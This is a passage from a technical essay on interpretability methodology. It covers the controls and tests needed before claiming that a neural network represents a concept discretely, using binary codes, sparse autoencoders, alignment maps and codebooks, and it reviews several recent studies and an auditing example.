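Most of the evidence from image classifiers and language models is either agreement between a bit or codebook entry and a human label, or a change in the target network's output when the code is edited. Agreement supports the claim that the concept can be read from the layer, and a change in output supports the claim that the network uses it. Both inferences depend on a premise the fitted model can't confirm. Neither kind of evidence helps much in determining whether the network itself represents the concept discretely.

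### Separating the network's work from the encoder's

If a bit matches "eyeglasses" on new photographs, the encoder can compute the concept from $h$. To credit the target network with the concept, we also need to know that the layer makes it easier to compute than it is from the photograph. The network computes $h$ from the photograph, so $h$ can't contain any information about eyeglasses that the photograph lacks. A deep encoder might also work out the concept from simpler details that the layer happens to preserve.

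Researchers can test this premise by fitting the same model to an untrained copy of the target network and to the raw inputs. They can also refit the model to the trained layer with a weaker encoder, such as one that thresholds a single weighted sum for each bit. The F1 scores below are invented to show how the results might look.

| Concept | Trained layer, deep encoder | Trained layer, weak encoder | Untrained copy, deep encoder | Raw pixels, deep encoder |
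|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bright photograph" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| "Eyeglasses" | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| "Looking at the camera" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Almost any processing of a photograph preserves its brightness, so the high score for brightness is not evidence about the effect of training. Training did make eyeglasses easy enough to detect that even a weak encoder can do it. The trained layer also helps with "looking at the camera", since the same encoder does much worse on pixels, but the layer probably contains the positions of the eyes and head separately, and the encoder has to combine them.

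A low score in a control can be misleading because an unsupervised code uses its bits for whatever varies most. The code for an untrained copy of the network might omit eyeglasses even though the copy's activations contain that information. Researchers should therefore also train a supervised probe of the same form as the encoder on each set of inputs. If the probes detect eyeglasses equally well in the trained network and the untrained copy, the difference between the two codes reflects which information fit in their limited bits.

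### Autoencoders fitted to random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained-network control to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One comparison used the models before any training. In another, they replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This keeps the weights at their trained scale, which matters because the scale of the activations affects what an autoencoder encodes. They also ran a negative control in which a word received a new random vector each time it appeared.

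The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activation had entries, with 32 active per token. Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used them to predict whether highlighted tokens activated those features. For Pythia-6.9B, the prediction scores for trained and randomised models overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider at the smallest model sizes.

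A random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find features that detect single words, and such features are easy to describe. In the untrained 6.9B model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", while a feature in the trained model responded to terms for economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one word and 2.08 nats for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the randomised ones. The trained model also had high-entropy features with accurate descriptions.

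These results show a weakness in average description scores. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess models and one-layer language models in which the trained network scored clearly better, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in untrained ones. For a named concept, the untrained control matters most when the concept closely follows particular words. An untrained network could easily yield a bit for "mentions baseball", but a bit for sarcasm would be surprising.

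### Random directions inside the autoencoder

A related control keeps the trained target network but randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze either the decoder's or the encoder's vectors at random values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's vectors could move as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at least 0.8.

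The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma. The explained variance is for one type of sparse autoencoder (JumpReLU) and the editing score for another (BatchTopK).

| Random part | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder, soft-frozen | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder, frozen | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder, frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test replaces some features of one word, such as "Paris", with those of another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit makes the language model place Paris in Japan without changing the other attributes it assigns to the city. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at preserving the rest.

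Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is mainly true of the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The editing scores of the strictly frozen versions are also less impressive than they look, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 by preserving every other attribute.

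The baselines do better on the other two measures. When a classifier had to predict a labelled concept from a single feature, the frozen-decoder and trained versions both scored 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. The tie is less surprising given that the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, trained freely in the frozen-decoder version. On description accuracy, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

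Neither study tested binary codes. The result for random networks probably carries over to them, since it depends on what the activations preserve, and a bit can detect a single word as well as a graded feature can. The result for random directions depends more on the number of latent variables. The Gemma autoencoders had 73,728 features, so some were likely to correlate with any given concept. Forty bits with random decoder vectors could span only 40 dimensions of a 2,048-dimensional layer, or about 2 percent of the variance if the variance were evenly spread. A trained 40-bit code should easily beat that, but the 8,192 bits of the Binary Autoencoder are closer to the sparse case. Testing each control on a binary code would take one extra training run.

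### When an edit changes the output

Suppose flipping bit 12 lowers a classifier's probability of "smiling". The later layers evidently respond to the difference between the flipped and unflipped decoded activations. To conclude that the classifier uses smiling as people define it, we must also assume that this difference represents only smiling. The flip could have the same effect if the bit's vector mainly reflects visible teeth.

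Researchers can test this assumption with photographs on which the two descriptions disagree, such as closed-mouth smiles and grimaces. They can check which description the bit's value matches, then copy that value from one photograph's code to another's and see which description correctly predicts the change in output.

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and look for parts of the network that play the same roles. They run the network on one input, but replace the value of the part supposed to hold a variable with the value it takes on another input. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The share of cases in which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Finding the right part of the network usually requires an alignment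 map, a reversible function that converts an activation into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Researchers replace those coordinates, then use the inverse map to convert the result back into an activation.

### How much an alignment map can do by itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, and it has five conditions:

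- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives a different activation for every input.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a perfect alignment exists between the network and any algorithm for the task.

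The proof relies on every input having its own activation. The map can therefore identify the input and write the value of any variable the algorithm would compute into one coordinate. Replacing that coordinate with a value from another input often gives a combination that no real activation has. The inverse map can turn this combination into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. So the map has in effect memorised the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the answers.

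Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to classify whether the first pair and the last pair were either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the early layers aligned well with an algorithm that computes both equalities, but the third layer aligned much less well. With a flexible non-linear map, alignment accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps achieved over 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random weights, though the task has only two possible answers.

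In the other main task, Pythia models had to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another with the recipient's name. The algorithm's single variable records the order in which the two names occur. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model could not do the task until about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it nearly perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained.

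These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but the maps did not always succeed. An algorithm that stores the first of the four vectors never got much above 50 percent with any map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. In the name task, maps trained on one set of names failed on sentences with new names. A map that works only for the names it was trained on looks more like memorisation than a discovery about the network, so it is useful to test maps on new material.

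Restricting the map to linear functions is another safeguard, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. They lean towards linear encoding because the accuracy of linear maps follows the model's own performance, but they say they can't formally justify this intuition. Linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may have learned some of the task.

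A binary autoencoder has the same encode, replace and decode steps as an alignment map, but training it with the ELBO makes it less likely to produce interventions that succeed when the network hasn't learned the concept. Alignment maps are trained directly on whether interventions succeed, while the ELBO measures only reconstruction and rate. The code also discards most of the activation, so it can't identify every input. The risk returns when researchers add the network's output to the training objective, as Tran and colleagues did, or fit many models and keep the one whose flips work best. Using a linear decoder, testing on new inputs and trying the method on an untrained copy of the network all help to detect the problem. Flips that work on an untrained network are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

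### Locating known variables

Features that score well on reconstruction may still be poor places to intervene. The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests this. One part compares ways of dividing a hidden vector into features and matching those features to a variable in an algorithm. A match is good if replacing the features has the same effect on the output as replacing the variable.

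The benchmark has four tasks: identifying the recipient's name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of objects, and school science questions. Each input comes with fixed counterfactual versions. For example, a multiple-choice question might have its answers reordered or labelled with different letters. Mueller and colleagues note that a model generally has to perform a task well for an analysis of how it does so to be meaningful. GPT-2 Small gets 92 percent of the recipient names right but only 6 percent of the colour questions, so a perfect alignment on the colour questions would be a warning sign.

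Distributed alignment search did best. This supervised method learns a linear change of coordinates by training on the algorithm's predictions for such replacements. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the hidden vector's untransformed units.

The supervised method had an advantage because it trained on the kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. The comparison between sparse features and plain units is more informative, since neither was fitted to the interventions. It suggests that accurate, sparse reconstruction doesn't by itself produce the variables a network computes with. The private test set for the name task contains names that don't appear in the public data, so a method can't succeed there by memorising names.

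This comparison did not include binary codes. They share the sparse autoencoder's main weakness, an objective that ignores the later layers, so there is no strong reason to expect them to do better. The benchmark accepts submissions, so this would be easy to test.

### Tests for a discrete representation

A binary model returns bits no matter what the layer contains. In the earlier example of evenly spread brightness, the split at 0.5 gives different codes to photographs at 0.49 and 0.51, which are almost equally bright, and the same code to photographs at 0.51 and 0.99. Researchers therefore need evidence other than the bits to claim that the network represents the concept in two states.

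One way to test whether a bit marks two separate states is to look for a gap between them. Researchers decode the latent code with the bit off and on, project real activations onto the line between the two decoded points, and count how many fall near the middle. In the brightness example, the middle fifth of the range contains 20 percent of the photographs, the same as in an even spread. Two separate states would leave it nearly empty. However, a missing gap doesn't rule out two states, because other variation in the layer can fill it in. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same variance has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

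A gap can also come from the data. If every face in a dataset is either grinning or neutral, even an untrained network might produce two clusters. A sequence of pictures that changes gradually from a neutral face to a smile can show whether the gap comes from the data or the network. If the activation changes steadily with the pictures, the network is tracking a quantity, but a sudden jump at one point would suggest that the network creates the two states itself.

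Another test compares the bit with a continuous latent variable at the same rate. The next table shows this comparison for one direction in a layer, using a bit that is on half the time and a Gaussian latent variable, both at a rate of 0.69 nats.

| Activations along the direction | Variance left unexplained by the bit | Variance left unexplained by the Gaussian variable |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 25% | 25% or slightly less |
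| Two tight clusters | Almost none | About 12% |

If the layer has two states, the bit should be clearly better than the continuous model. If the layer's activations are spread evenly, the bit has no advantage, and the continuous model can also use a higher rate to record finer differences. The comparison is informative only if the two models have matching rates, because otherwise either could win by encoding more.

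In the remaining test, researchers move the activation in small steps from one decoded point to the other and record the target network's output at each step. An abrupt change between two flat stretches suggests that the later layers respond only to which side of a threshold the activation is on, while a steady change suggests that they respond to how far it has moved.

The output has to be the score before the sigmoid, because the probability can look like a switch even when the score rises in a straight line. If the score rises steadily from −20 to 20, the probability is 0.018 two fifths of the way along and 0.982 three fifths of the way. The test can't find a threshold in the last hidden layer of a classifier, because the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations and so always changes in a straight line. In earlier layers, the intermediate activations may not correspond to any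 real input, so it helps to repeat the test with the gradually changing pictures.

The tests can disagree. A network might represent "smiling" as two clusters while its later layers respond to small differences within each cluster, or it might represent smiling as a graded quantity to which later layers apply a threshold. Such disagreements would be worth reporting, because calling both cases "a discrete representation" would hide the difference.

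### A codebook fitted to a frozen video model

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, argues that discrete structure found by a separate model can belong to the network under study. Liu trained a codebook with eight entries on the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the hidden representation of masked parts of a clip. The activations came from 48 short videos of five activities, including archery, bowling and marching. Liu kept V-JEPA 2 frozen, so it could not adapt to the codebook, and trained the codebook without category labels. Liu therefore concludes that any symbolic structure is "attributable entirely" to the pre-trained representations.

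The experiment compared how often videos from five categories fell under each codebook entry. Most videos in every category fell under the same entry, including nearly all the archery videos, about 90 percent of the bowling videos and about 70 percent of the marching videos. About 10 percent of the bowling videos fell under another entry. Liu reports a p-value of 0.0001 for the difference between archery and bowling, and a smaller p-value for the difference between archery and marching.

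The evidence for these differences is much weaker than reported. Each category has at most ten videos, so 10 percent is a single video. A chi-squared test with the usual correction gives the reported p-value if each video is counted 16 times, the number of frames sampled from each. If each video is counted once, an exact test gives a p-value of 1.0 for bowling and about 0.2 for marching. Liu acknowledges that observations from the same video are not independent and that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos. The experiment therefore doesn't reliably show that the codebook distinguishes the categories.

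The argument about attribution is still worth considering, because a larger experiment could produce a real difference. The best reply in its favour comes from information theory. Once training is over, the codebook entry is a function of the activation, so it can't contain more information about the category $c$ than the activation does:

$$I(\text{entry};\,c)\le I(h;\,c).$$

If the codebook entries predict the category, the information must have been in $h$. Training the codebook didn't change the frozen network, and it used no labels from which the codebook could have learned the categories. The same argument applies to any binary code fitted to a frozen layer.

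The reply supports the claim that information about the concept can be read from the activations. It doesn't show that the representation is discrete, because the same codebook would also divide an even spread of activations into separate entries. It also doesn't show that the video model's training was responsible, since the information comes from the videos. Liu's baseline fed Gaussian noise through the pipeline, which tests whether the codebook produces differences from unstructured inputs. To test the effect of training, the relevant control would be an untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 shown the same videos.

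Training places codebook entries where activations are dense, so the boundaries between entries tend to fall in gaps if gaps exist. A codebook is therefore a reasonable way to look for candidate gaps, but researchers still have to check them. Liu acknowledges that the division into entries may partly reflect the method and leaves an analysis of the continuous activations for later work. Liu also describes the differences between categories as graded rather than categorical. If so, the experiment is evidence against discrete states in V-JEPA 2, or at least against states that match these activities.

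### What a missing concept shows

People who use these methods to audit a model may care most about the concepts they don't find. Suppose an auditor fits a binary code to a hidden layer of a medical classifier, and no bit matches patients' ethnicity. The layer might lack that information, or the code might have omitted it.

Under this objective, the best code includes a bit for a concept only if the concept explains enough variance to offset the bit's entropy. A concept that is present in 1 percent of inputs and shifts the activation by three times the noise's standard deviation explains too little, even with a learned prior and $\beta=1$. Yet a supervised probe along the same direction would rank an input with the concept above one without it 98 percent of the time. The code also omits concepts that change the activations only slightly, however much they affect the network's output.

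To measure how much autoencoders can miss, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 features. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, to imitate the many rare features in language models. Four types of sparse autoencoder all explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If an autoencoder recovered exactly the most frequent 8 percent, it would miss a feature present in 1 of 50 activations.

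Even when all the features were equally common, one type recovered only 3 of the 3,200, while the best recovered 99.9 percent. The type that recovered 3 still explained about two thirds of the variance, and a researcher with real activations would see only that figure, with no sign that nearly every feature was missing. These percentages depend on having 32 times as many features as dimensions, and they don't transfer to a small binary code, but a small code has even less room for rare concepts.

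The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. A concept missing from one run may therefore appear in another. They recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

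A concept can also be present in the code without matching any single bit. A graded concept such as age may be spread over several bits that each cover part of the range, and another concept may appear only as the XOR of two bits. A probe trained on the whole code would detect some of these cases. Comparing it with a probe trained on $h$ would show whether the fitted model discarded information about the concept.

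It is better to start an audit from the concept than from the code. If the auditor already knows that ethnicity matters, a supervised probe and a supervised search for directions that affect the output are more sensitive than checking whether an unsupervised bit encodes it. The results of MIB are consistent with this. Unsupervised bits are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to test.

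An auditor who wants to report that a code contains no bit for a concept should measure how often the method would have found one. One way is to add artificial concept vectors of known size and frequency to the activations, refit the code, and count how many it recovers. The auditor can then state the size and frequency at which the method would probably have detected a concept, which is more informative than reporting that it found nothing. Even if the code recovers all 20 added vectors, the true miss rate for concepts of that kind could be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and real concepts may be harder to recover than added vectors.
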